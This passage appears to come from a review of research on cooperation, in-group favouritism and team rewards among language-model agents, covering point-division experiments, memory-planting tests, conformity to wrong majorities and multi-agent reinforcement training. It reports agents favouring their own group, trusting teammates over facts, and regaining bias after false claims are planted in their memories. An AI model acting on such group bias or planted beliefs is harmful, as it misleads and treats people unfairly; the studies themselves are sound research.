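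An experiment could separate the two explanations by having three agents play only their teammates, with the same payoffs and the same instruction to maximise the team's score. One version of the prompt would mention no other team, and the other would add that a second team is playing the same games and that the higher score wins. Any difference in cooperation would then come from the rival.

A third version could keep the rival but ask each agent to maximise its own score, to test whether rivalry increases cooperation within a team even without a team goal. All versions should use the same team names because a label alone can affect how agents behave. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which agents favoured others who shared an arbitrary label.

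### The first move against an unknown opponent

This objection also applies to the first-round result. Agents could not tell whether they faced a teammate, but they could know the odds. Two of each agent's five opponents were teammates in the combined condition, while none were under group competition. An unknown opponent in the combined condition was therefore more likely to be someone whose points counted for the agent's team.

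If only the first round and the team's points count, an agent's best choice depends on how likely its unknown opponent is to cooperate. If the opponent cooperates, cooperating instead of defecting lowers the team's score by 0.8 points on average, because the team gains 1 point when the opponent is a teammate (2 times in 5) and loses 2 when the opponent is a rival (3 times in 5). If the opponent defects, cooperating raises the team's score by 0.6 points on average. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the opponent cooperates is below 3/7, or about 43%. If every agent reasoned this way, they would settle on cooperating about 43% of the time.

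Phi4 cooperated in exactly 43% of first rounds in the combined condition, and Qwen3 in 39%. The close match is probably a coincidence, because the same reasoning predicts no cooperation under group competition, where these models cooperated in 29% and 26% of first rounds. The reasoning also leaves out the personal goal, and an agent that weighed both goals equally would defect against a stranger if only that round counted. Still, the mix of opponents gives team-minded agents a reason to cooperate more in the combined condition, whether or not rivalry creates loyalty.

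Later rounds gave agents another reason to cooperate on the first move. The match usually continued, and the prompt then revealed who the opponent was, so an agent that opened by defecting might have spoiled its relationship with a teammate. Tonini and Galke still call cooperation on the first move "one-shot", which they define as cooperation with no prospect of meeting again. The players in Papua New Guinea, by contrast, met only once.

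The statistical evidence is also weaker for first rounds. For Qwen3 and Phi4, the combined condition beats each of the others by 12 to 14 percentage points, a little over two standard errors. Even that holds only if every opening move is an independent observation, but the 150 opening moves in the combined condition came from only five tournaments per model, in which the agents were reacting to earlier matches.

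A proper test of cooperation with strangers would need matches that end after one round. The prompt could identify the opponent only as a teammate or a rival. If the prompt gave no information about the opponent, the share of teammates among opponents would have to be the same with and without a rival team.

Newer models may well behave differently from the small ones Tonini and Galke tested. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, found that recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. Because they start from so little cooperation, a rival would have more room to raise it, but the small models' cooperation rates are a poor guide to how newer models would play.

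### Pressure without a rival team

Agents can face pressure from sources other than a rival team. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) simulated five agents, each running on a different small model, that needed energy to keep operating. The agents earned energy by answering exam questions and used some with every token they generated. Larger models used more energy per token. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another agent donated some.

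Each agent was prompted to maximise its own energy in one condition and the total energy of all five agents in the other. No agent donated under the individual goal. Under the shared goal, donations made up 29% of one agent's actions and between 0% and 13% of the others'. Almost all donations went to the two agents with the largest models, which shut down at least once in every run. The donations kept these two active for about 19 and 10 of the 30 rounds, instead of 14 and 5.

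The rescues used a lot of energy. The most generous agent shut down in two of the five runs with the shared goal, but never with the individual goal. All five agents used more energy than they gained under the shared goal, whereas three had gained more than they used under the individual goal. Trying to maximise the total thus seems to have reduced it. The agents were cohesive in the sense that they made sacrifices for the team, but they were bad at judging what would help it.

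Changing the goal had a large effect here even without a rival team, which makes the control missing from the tournament more important. Greater hardship alone did not have this effect. When Hansen and colleagues halved the available jobs, agents with the individual goal still donated nothing, and the most generous agent under the shared goal donated slightly less often than before. When they charged all models the same price per token, no agent ran out of energy and no agent donated under either goal. The agents used donations to revive each other rather than to share more generally.

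The agents with the individual goal were not especially hostile either. In another version, any agent could cheaply sabotage a job so that whoever attempted it earned nothing. Only one agent did this, four times, all under the individual goal.

In the shared-disaster game of Huynh and colleagues, most models gave about the same amount whatever the risk. Human groups playing by the same rules had reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Because a catastrophe leaves a player with nothing, strong risk aversion could explain why the models gave similar amounts at every risk above zero, but not why they gave money when there was no risk.

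Huynh and colleagues also isolated the effect of stating a goal. They first replaced loaded words such as "disaster" with neutral ones, which made little difference for most models, and then added a sentence saying that only the player's own cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, this sentence cut Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok 4.20 still gave away almost everything. It also made GPT-5.6 Luna respond to the size of the risk, so that the model gave 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%. The other models still adjusted little to risk.

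They did not test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff, so they cannot tell whether models changed their behaviour because the prompt stated a goal at all or because the goal was selfish. But since one sentence in the prompt can remove nearly all of a model's contributions, an experiment on rivalry needs to keep the stated goal fixed.

The flat response to risk suggests varying how much winning is worth in team tournaments, to test whether agents respond to the strength of the rivalry or merely to its mention. Tonini and Galke could not test this because they used one level of competition, in which the team with the higher score won.

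Their tournaments also used copies of a single model, which can hide how fragile a team is. In the disaster game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the team succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. The team had planned to contribute exactly enough, so one missing contribution made it fail.

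Such free-riders can also spread if agents copy whoever earns more, because the player who contributes least keeps the most. Huynh and colleagues calculated how often a single team of six would reach the target if its models were selected through this kind of imitation. At a risk of 90%, teams would reach it in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the models were chosen at random.

Selection between groups can counteract this, as the evolutionary theory suggests, but it does not always do so. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated populations in which successful strategies from language models spread by imitation. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. In groups of four, selection between groups preserved some cooperation in a public goods game and in a game about a shared resource, but not in a game where the group had to prevent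 a collective disaster.

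## Why language-model agents favour their own group

The agents in the tournament had team names as well as rivals and goals, and a name alone can change how a language model treats others. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen found that agents' favouritism towards their own group came mostly from what they had seen each other do, rather than from the group's name. Agents favoured whichever group they had seen their own group favour, even when that was the other group.

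### Dividing points, free or at a cost

Each of Chen's simulated societies had eight agents, split at random into two groups with meaningless names such as Circle and Square. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The groups were not competing for anything. A log recorded who gave what to whom and each agent's group, and by the end an agent had about thirty entries to read.

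Each agent then made a series of one-off choices, without seeing its answers to the others. The choices came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the prompt included the log. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the number it gives to the outsider. Chen used it to calculate two effects:

- The label effect is the favouritism that appears when the prompt shows group names and no log, compared with a prompt that shows neither.
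- The history effect is the favouritism that the log adds when the group names are visible in both cases.

Earlier experiments with arbitrary groups asked a model to divide points between two others and gave it nothing either way. Chen ran this free version and a costly one, in which the agent could keep any of the ten points for itself. The tests covered fifteen OpenAI models and, for the main experiments, three Claude models, with about 4,400 societies in total. These are some of the results, in points out of ten:

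| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.6 | 0.3 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
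| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when giving was free. When giving had a cost, the effect fell in all twelve, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. The history effect rose instead, to about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It had been small when giving was free because the models already gave most of the points to their own group based on the label alone.

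Three models split the points evenly almost every time: gpt-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The small gpt-4.1-nano showed only slight favouritism.

The label effect fell partly because an agent that keeps points has fewer to divide. In a smaller test of the prompt, agents kept about four points when they could, and the label effect was about 2.6. If they would have split the other six points evenly without the label, they gave about 4.3 (72%) to their own group and 1.7 to the other group. By the same calculation, gpt-4.1-mini's label effect of 6.2 in the free version means that its own group received 81% of the points. The label's influence on how agents split the points therefore fell less than the label effect did.

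The history effect has the opposite problem, because most models also gave away more of their ten points when they read a log. They kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a log and at most 2.8 with one. Suppose a model gives two points to its own group and keeps the rest, then reads a log and gives its group all ten. Its favouritism rises from 2 to 10, although its preference between the groups has not changed. The extra generosity is still interesting, since giving up points for teammates is a form of cohesion, but it makes the history effect hard to interpret as bias alone.

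In other tests, the agents' favouritism extended to newcomers who had a group name but had never played. It also grew with the number of rounds in the log, although two rounds produced nearly the full effect in some models.

Favouritism also depended on agents being able to identify each other. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, simulated 500 turns of interaction in six model families. Favouritism remained after the group names were removed, and Lee interpreted this as a bias that standard tests miss. But the agents could still recognise each other as individuals. When Chen hid the group names and also gave the two candidates new handles, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models.

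### Copying what the group does

Chen then replaced the real logs with invented ones. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. A fourth log kept the pattern of groups favouring themselves, but the teammate in the coming choice had been stingy towards the agent and the outsider had been generous. Giving had a cost, and the final choice did not show the group names. Positive numbers mean that the agent favoured its own group:

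| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy teammate, generous outsider |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

After a log of even splits, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points on every model. After a log in which the agent's own group favoured the other group, favouritism was negative on every model, meaning that the agents favoured the other group too. An agent that identified with its group should have favoured it in both cases. The reversal also makes it unlikely that the models were just repeating psychology experiments from their training data, because people in those experiments favour their own group.

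The same mechanism explains why gpt-6-astra had looked so fair. It began every game with an even split, so it only ever saw even splits. After reading that others favoured their own group, it favoured its own by 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly copied such favouritism, though it did copy generosity towards the other group.

Chen calls the mechanism conformity to observed behaviour. That may be too narrow, because thirteen of the OpenAI models also favoured their group by 4.5 to 8.2 points when the log showed only their own past choices, with nobody else to conform to. These models may be continuing whatever pattern is in the prompt. For gpt-6-astra, conformity is the better description, because it favoured its group by only 0.2 points when shown its own past choices but by 5.0 when shown those of others.

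In the fourth log, an individual's record conflicted with the group's. Eleven OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still gave more to the stingy teammate. When the choice also showed the group names, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o went back to slightly favouring the teammate.

### When the other group attacks

One of Chen's experiments comes closer to rivalry. After the ten real rounds, agents read an invented continuation in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed their group for five rounds. This had no consistent effect on favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points for gpt-4o and fell by 2.0 for gpt-5.1. gpt-6-astra's reported identification with its group rose by 4.5 points on a scale from −6 to +6, but it treated teammates it had never met exactly as before.

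Many agents also left their group when it was attacked, if they could join a neutral one. With only two groups, leaving meant joining the attackers, and almost no agent said it would leave. Chen then added a neutral third group and deducted three of an agent's ten points for switching. Every agent running on gpt-4.1, gpt-4o or gpt-6-astra switched, as did 30–72% of those on several other strong models. Agents on some of these models had previously said in every case that they would stay. Most of the agents that left joined the neutral group. When there was no attack, no agent left its group on 13 of the 15 models.

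An outside attack can therefore break up a team whose members seemed loyal only because they had no good alternative. The agents in this experiment could not fight back or protect each other, so the experiment does not show whether they would have stayed if they could have defended the group.

### Betrayal and disgrace

Attacks from inside the group did more consistent damage. In another continuation, two named teammates targeted an agent for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. The agent's reported identification with its group turned negative on every model. On 12 of 15 models, it also gave much less to teammates who had taken no part, and agents mostly kept the points instead of giving them to the other group. Agents that only watched this happen to a teammate lost about half as much attachment as the victim.

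Chen compared four ways in which the story could continue. These are the results for gpt-5.6-terra at round 30, fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended:

| What followed the betrayal | Identification with the group (−6 to +6) | Favouritism (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| The two offenders apologised | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| They returned the points | +0.3 | 6.9 |
| The rest of the group publicly reprimanded them | +1.6 | 9.3 |

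The reprimand worked best on 14 of 15 models, while apologies and returned points were about as effective as each other. This makes sense if agents copy what their group accepts. Teammates who stand by during a betrayal make it look normal, and a reprimand corrects that impression in a way the offenders' own apology cannot. Even after victims' relationship with the group was repaired, the strong models still gave the offenders almost nothing. Chen tested each response in a separate set of societies and not in combination, so both reprimanding the offenders and returning the points might work better still.

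Disgrace had a different effect because the cheater's victim was not a teammate. On all 15 models, agents reported less pride in their group after reading that a member had cheated in a tournament. On 14 of them, nearly every agent gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly, and agents gave the cheater nothing when they divided points. But they treated the other members of the group almost exactly as before. Agents on the gpt-4 family, the mini models and o3 were 1 to 4.3 points more lenient towards a cheater from their own group than towards one from the other group.

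The group's reaction affected whether agents punished the cheater themselves. After a public condemnation, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that paid to disavow the cheater fell from 100% to 67%, apparently because the group had already disavowed the cheater for them. When the group excused the cheating, the share fell to 44% for gpt-4.1, 42% for gpt-4o and 8% for o3, although agents felt less attached to a group that made excuses. The Claude models again varied, with every Haiku 4.5 agent paying to disavow a cheater, compared with 12% of Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Opus 5.5 agents.

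One member's good deed did not improve the group's reputation either. Chen had expected agents to be more generous towards the whole group after a tournament winner shared the prize, but they treated only the winner better. This may be because forming a norm seems to require repeated behaviour, and the winner had acted only once.

### Changing sides

Agents rarely left a group that had treated them well, even for a richer one. Chen created three groups of four with very different levels of wealth and, after the ten rounds, let every agent switch groups for free and take its own wealth along. With eight of the fifteen models, no agent switched, and with six more, at most 10% did. Agents that stayed mostly gave their teammates' past support as the reason.

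A personal invitation from the richest other group was more persuasive to some models. All gpt-4o-mini agents and 93% of gpt-4o agents accepted, as did about half of those running gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.1. Almost no agents running gpt-5.2, gpt-5.4, o3 or the Claude models accepted. A rival could therefore recruit members of a team built from the weaker models without offering to pay them.

After moving to a new group, agents on 14 of 15 models favoured strangers from that group over strangers from the old one. Agents on some models, including o3 and gpt-6-astra, kept giving points to former teammates who had been good to them, while those on gpt-5.6-terra and the gpt-4 family switched completely to the new group. On 11 of the 15 models, members of the new group gave about nine points to an established teammate and one to the newcomer. Chen attributes this to the newcomer's lack of a record,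 since nobody punished agents for deserting.

### Humans and hostile neighbours

The experiments described so far measure how agents treat their own side. Other studies examine when agents turn against outsiders, and whether they might see humans as outsiders.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, split 64 gpt-4o-mini agents into two groups and had them choose among 13 ways to divide points between two others. In one version, option 1 gave the first recipient 18 points and the second 6, option 7 gave each 12, and option 13 gave them 7 and 18. When the first recipient was a teammate and the second an outsider, the agents chose option 4.2 on average, close to a split of 15 to 9. When both recipients came from the same group, the average was about 6.9, close to an even split.

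The bias disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human, and the average choice was 6.7. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm of treating humans fairly. The norm depends on what the agent believes, because the bias returned when the researchers planted false statements in the agents' profiles or memories suggesting that the humans were not real. A filter that stopped agents from storing unverified claims about identity largely prevented the bias from returning.

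Chen's criticism of tests where giving requires no sacrifice applies here, since the agents never lost points through their choices. In Chen's tests of gpt-4o-mini, the label effect fell from 2.7 points to 1.5 when giving required a sacrifice. The comparison between agents and humans is more reliable than the estimate of the bias's size, because giving required no sacrifice in either case. But nobody has tested whether agents would still treat humans fairly if they had to give something up to do so.

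In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied open hostility by simulating a town of 25 agents, split into two arbitrary groups, for three days. The agents planned their days, moved around and talked to each other, while a program repeatedly added statements to their prompts about whether the other group threatened their safety and resources or their values and traditions.

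Material threats increased hostile acts about twice as strongly as threats to values (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). When agents already perceived a material threat, a threat to their values added almost nothing. Hostile acts were less common in the hour after peaceful contact between the groups, but the experiment did not control when that contact occurred, so other differences between agents or situations might explain the link.

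The criticism of free giving does not apply to this study, because it counted hostile acts rather than asking agents to divide points. However, its prompts included statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", so agents may have acted out a feeling the researchers had assigned them. Abdurahman and colleagues also chose models from the Mistral family because the safety training of models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppresses hostility. Their result concerns how such a model acts once it treats a threat as real, and agents that only read about an attack, as in Chen's experiment, may not treat it that way.

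The two experiments are compatible because one measures hostility towards outsiders and the other measures generosity towards teammates. These are separate motives, as the experiment with two pools of money showed for people.

### Believing teammates over the facts

Favouritism can also affect whose information agents accept. In *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent with an assigned personality answered a question after reading the answers of two other agents, one with a similar personality and one with a different one. On a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o scored 87% when a very similar agent was right and a very different one was wrong. When only the very different agent was right, GPT-4o scored 58%, not much better than the 53% it scored when both were wrong. Hiding the personalities removed most of the bias.

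Part of this preference might be reasonable. In a sample prompt, the agent is a software engineer, the similar agent is a data scientist who thinks analytically, and the different agent is an artist who relies on intuition. The engineer may trust the data scientist more on a technical question because of expertise rather than loyalty.

Arbitrary groups avoid this problem. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven others. Without group names, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.4% when all seven belonged to the model's own colour group and fell to 4.2% when they belonged to the other group. A wrong human majority influenced the models about as much as a majority with no group names, so here too the models did not treat humans like other outsiders.

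Averaged over several ways of forming groups, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, rising to 21.4% when a member of the other group gave the right answer. A team may become more confident in a mistake when an outsider points it out. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of these effects, although small differences between the colour groups remained. Lei and colleagues told their agents to give only an answer, so their results may also overstate the bias of agents that reason first.

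These tasks involve no points to keep, so Chen's comparison between giving that reduces the giver's own points and giving that does not doesn't apply exactly. But the agents lost nothing by answering wrongly. An equivalent test would reward correct answers, to show whether favouritism in answers to factual questions also shrinks when something is at stake.

### Setting norms in a team

If agents copy what they have seen their team do, the first few rounds strongly affect how they behave later. A designer could start a team with a log of the behaviour it should adopt, and should check what norm the agents establish when left alone. Copying also makes a team vulnerable, because agents that have always been fair, like those running gpt-6-astra, can change quickly once the log shows others behaving differently. Those entries could come from a new member or from an intruder who can edit the log.

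An explicit decision can help establish a norm. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that shared a fish stock and had no rival team. In each round, agents could propose rules in plain language and vote on them, and all agents then received the winning one. Societies with voting but no information about which agents were doing best lasted 27 rounds on average before the stock collapsed or an agent starved. Those with that information but no voting lasted 18 rounds, and those with neither lasted 16.

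With voting alone, societies running gpt-4o lasted only 17 rounds, while those running the other two models in this test lasted 32. Gupta and colleagues also found that voting alone was especially effective among agents that started out selfish, perhaps because agents that can see who is doing best tend to copy whoever is currently taking the most.

When agents judge information, the aim is to make them pay less attention to who belongs to the team. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others', and verifying identities instead of trusting labels. Lei and colleagues got the best results by instructing agents to judge answers only on accuracy and ignore any similarity to the source. Testing each agent alone is not enough. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical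 model that interactions between agents can split a whole population along group lines, even when only some agents are biased.

Small changes to a prompt can also undo a norm or create one. When Chen rewrote the instructions as plain prose, the history effect in the costly task fell from 3.8 points to −0.1 for gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.5 to 0.6 for gpt-4o. In the free task, replacing the word "group" with "team" raised the label effect to the full ten points for gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra. Incidental information also mattered, as favouritism in gpt-4.1-mini was 6.7 points when the prompt left out how rich each agent was and 4.0 when it included this. Nine of the stronger models kept a history effect above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried, so their norms are less likely to depend on phrasing. Designers using weaker models need to retest the team's behaviour after rewriting the prompt.

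## A language model trained on team rewards

A reworded prompt can undo a norm that an earlier prompt established, because prompts don't change the model itself. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what the model does and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When several agents work on one task, the developer has to choose whether to score each agent on its own results, the team's results or a mixture.

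### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a mixture for OpenAI Five, a system that learned the computer game Dota 2 by playing against copies of itself. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each defend a base and try to destroy the other team's. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that five copies of one neural network controlled a team's five heroes. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of the usual 117 heroes.

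Each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a game, so a reward for winning says little about which of them helped. Berner and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards, such as for collecting gold or damaging buildings. They then mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average:

r = (1 − τ) × (own reward) + τ × (average reward of the five heroes)

The weight τ, which they called team spirit, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that one hero earns 10 and its four teammates earn nothing, so that the average is 2:

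- With τ = 0.3, the hero that earned the reward receives 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.6.
- With τ = 1, all five receive 2.

This is the earlier formula for mixed motives with τ = 1 − α, except that it uses the team's average instead of its total. Averaging divides the team's gain by the number of members, so τ must be high for a sacrifice to increase a member's reward. In the three-player public goods game described earlier, giving one unit lowers the giver's own payoff by 0.50 and raises the team's average by about 0.17. Giving therefore increases the giver's reward only if τ is above 3/4.

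Berner and colleagues wanted the whole team to win, but they started with τ = 0.3 and raised it during training, to 0.8 in one long run and to 1 in another. They started low because, when all five heroes share a reward that one of them earned, the other four also become more likely to repeat whatever they happened to be doing. This is the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out whose actions led to a result. It matters most early in training, when each hero still has to learn to move and fight.

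In shorter test runs, heroes with no team spirit learned fastest at first, but those with τ = 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best late in training, but the heroes in these runs were still far less skilled than the final system when the runs ended.

The training process subtracted the average reward of the five opposing heroes from each hero's reward. An event that lowered one opponent's reward by 5 therefore raised the reward of every hero on the other side by 1, whatever the value of τ, so even heroes with no team spirit gained when a teammate harmed the rival team. An act that helped all ten heroes equally added nothing to their rewards. Without the subtraction, two teams run by the same network could both have earned more by collecting gold instead of fighting.

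Cohesion also caused a problem when, at one stage, the five heroes stuck together on one path and fought whoever they met there. This brought quick gains but gave up the resources on the rest of the map. Berner and colleagues began assigning heroes to different paths and penalising them for leaving, though a later test suggested that the penalty made little difference.

They also tried rewarding only wins and losses. The heroes needed far more practice, but they learned to beat a simple scripted opponent and to coordinate fights late in the game. A reward based only on the team's result was therefore enough to teach some cooperation.

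### One score for the whole organisation

Zarov and colleagues applied this idea to Avalon-M1-Mini, a language model whose copies work together like a small company. A chief agent reads the task, hires up to eight specialists and gives each a role. The agents share files and a message board, and can read the full records of each other's work. They have the same weights and differ only in their instructions and what they have read since receiving them.

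In most of the training, 16 organisations attempt the same task separately. The program compares each organisation's total earnings with the average of the 16. The result, called the advantage, is positive for organisations that did better than average. Training then applies this one number to every token the organisation's agents wrote, which resembles setting τ to 1 from the start. If one specialist solves the problem while another duplicates its work, both become more likely to repeat what they did.

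Researchers usually try to avoid this. Some estimate how well the team would have done without a given agent, and others train only the agent that assigns the work. *Stronger Together* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes another difficulty. The standard training method compares several answers to the same prompt, but agents in a team read different prompts depending on their role and turn. Comparing whole organisations avoids this problem because all 16 start from the same task.

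Useless behaviour should appear about as often in bad organisations as in good ones, so its effects should cancel out over many comparisons, though this takes a lot of data. Zarov and colleagues trained on between 200 and 900 such groups at a time, and they are unsure whether the method alone would work for hundreds of agents.

A shared score removes the usual reason for free-riding, since an agent that holds back keeps nothing for itself. But the score can still reinforce an agent's idleness by accident when the rest of the team does well. Other parts of the training encouraged teamwork more directly. Organisations lost reward if they hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, and a time limit made it worthwhile to work in parallel. Each organisation's advantage depended on how the other 15 did, but it had no rival to fight, since it could neither help nor hinder them.

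### Better answers or faster ones

Organisations with a budget of eight specialists beat a single agent running on the same model in 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 percentage points on average across all 16. Much of this came from doing more work. On most tasks, an organisation wrote four to eight times as much text as a single agent, so Zarov and colleagues added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to write as much as the organisation before it could submit an answer. In the other, eight agents worked without any contact, and a ninth run of the model chose the best answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

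| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation | One agent, as much text | Eight separate agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 49.4 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

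On the benchmarks where the organisation beat a single agent, a single agent allowed to write as much as the organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain. The eight separate agents scored within a point of the organisation on average. They did best on tasks where at least one of eight attempts often succeeds and a correct answer is easy to recognise. The organisation did best when the task required dividing the work and combining the results.

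The clearer benefit was speed. The organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed to write the same amount, and in just over half the time of the separate agents. These times were calculated from fixed writing speeds, so they don't depend on how busy the computers were.

More specialists did not always help. Scores on the proofs were 45.2% with a budget of four specialists and 39.0% with a budget of eight. In long training tasks, coordination took up 12% of working time with a budget of one specialist and 30% with eight.

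The agents also learned to organise themselves differently. In software projects, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11%, and the lead usually wrote the core of the program while others tested and reviewed it. Across all tasks, the share of organisations in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. A single score for everyone seems to be able to teach agents to divide work and check it, but these results don't show whether they would also help others when no shared score rewards it.

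### The same model in games it had not practised

To find out, Zarov and colleagues tested the model in small games at several points between step 50 and step 200, the end of training. Only one game had an opposing team. In that game, eight agents in two teams could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or put them into a pool that benefited all eight.

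At step 50, the agents spent 56% of their tokens against the other team, although its members were copies of the same model. This fell to about 2% at steps 150–165 and then rose to 10–12% by the end. The share they kept for themselves rose from 20% to between 47% and 58%, and they also gave more to their own team. The pool for everyone never received more than 1%. After step 50, training on team rewards did not make the agents more hostile to outsiders, but it did not lead them to cooperate across teams either. People in the two-pool experiment described earlier had mostly avoided harming the other side from the start.

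In a public goods game without punishment, the agents contributed 49% of their endowment at step 50 of training, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at the end. They always contributed generously at the start of a game, but from step 150 onwards, 71% of games had no contributions in the last round, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

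The decline was steadier in the stag hunt. A hunt succeeded only if at least six of eight agents chose the stag, while choosing the hare guaranteed 4 tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. An agent that expects others to be cautious has good reason to be cautious too. If each of the other seven independently chooses the stag with a probability of 56%, at least five of them join it, as a successful hunt requires, only about a third of the time. The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation, since it mentioned the safety of the hare more and more often while openly self-interested language did not increase.

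In a game about a shared fish stock, the agents asked for almost exactly the sustainable amount, and the stock never collapsed. But the game gave them that figure, so they may simply have followed it.

The last game put eight agents on a vessel with too little air, where two had to leave for the other six to survive. Early in training, too many volunteered, causing 0.73 unnecessary deaths per game. That figure fell to 0.20 at step 200, but the first failures to save the crew also occurred then. In 2 of 30 games, the crew drew lots, most of the agents drawn declined to leave, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

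Results of this kind can depend heavily on wording. In *GovSim*, a simulation of agents that share a resource, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let agents vote on a law that could remove one of them for the good of the group. Agents volunteered for their own removal 91% of the time when the prompt ended with one sentence and 2.5% of the time when it ended with another. An appeal to communal duty made them more willing to be removed themselves but no more willing to expel someone else. A trend in one version of the vessel game may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would treat sacrifice in general.

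### Did cooperation become conditional?

Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made the model's cooperation more conditional. It lasted where the rules enforced it or where it was beneficial within the game, and it declined where agents had to trust each other.

The stag hunt supports this reading well. The public goods game supports it less, because contributions already depended on punishment at step 50, when agents gave about half of their endowment without it and nearly all with it. With further training, contributions without punishment rose, then fell back to roughly their step 50 level. The tests also begin at step 50, so they can't show what the first quarter of training did.

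A larger gap is that Zarov and colleagues could not afford to train a comparable model as a single agent on the same tasks. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the team reward caused these changes or whether any reinforcement learning on those tasks would have. For some long tasks, such as trading, the training used a scoring method meant to make agents more risk-averse. That could have taught them to prefer a guaranteed hare whether or not they worked in a team.

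Longer reasoning is another possible explanation. In the stag hunt, each agent's reasoning grew from about 700 words to about 1,100. Two studies from 2025 found that models built to reason at length before answering often contribute less to public goods, but neither study trained models on team rewards.

### Reasoning models as free-riders

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a public goods game once in groups of four, in which each player gave either all or none of its 100 points and the pot then doubled. They compared models with and without built-in reasoning from four developers. The table gives the number of contributions in 100 trials:

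| Developer | Without built-in reasoning | With built-in reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
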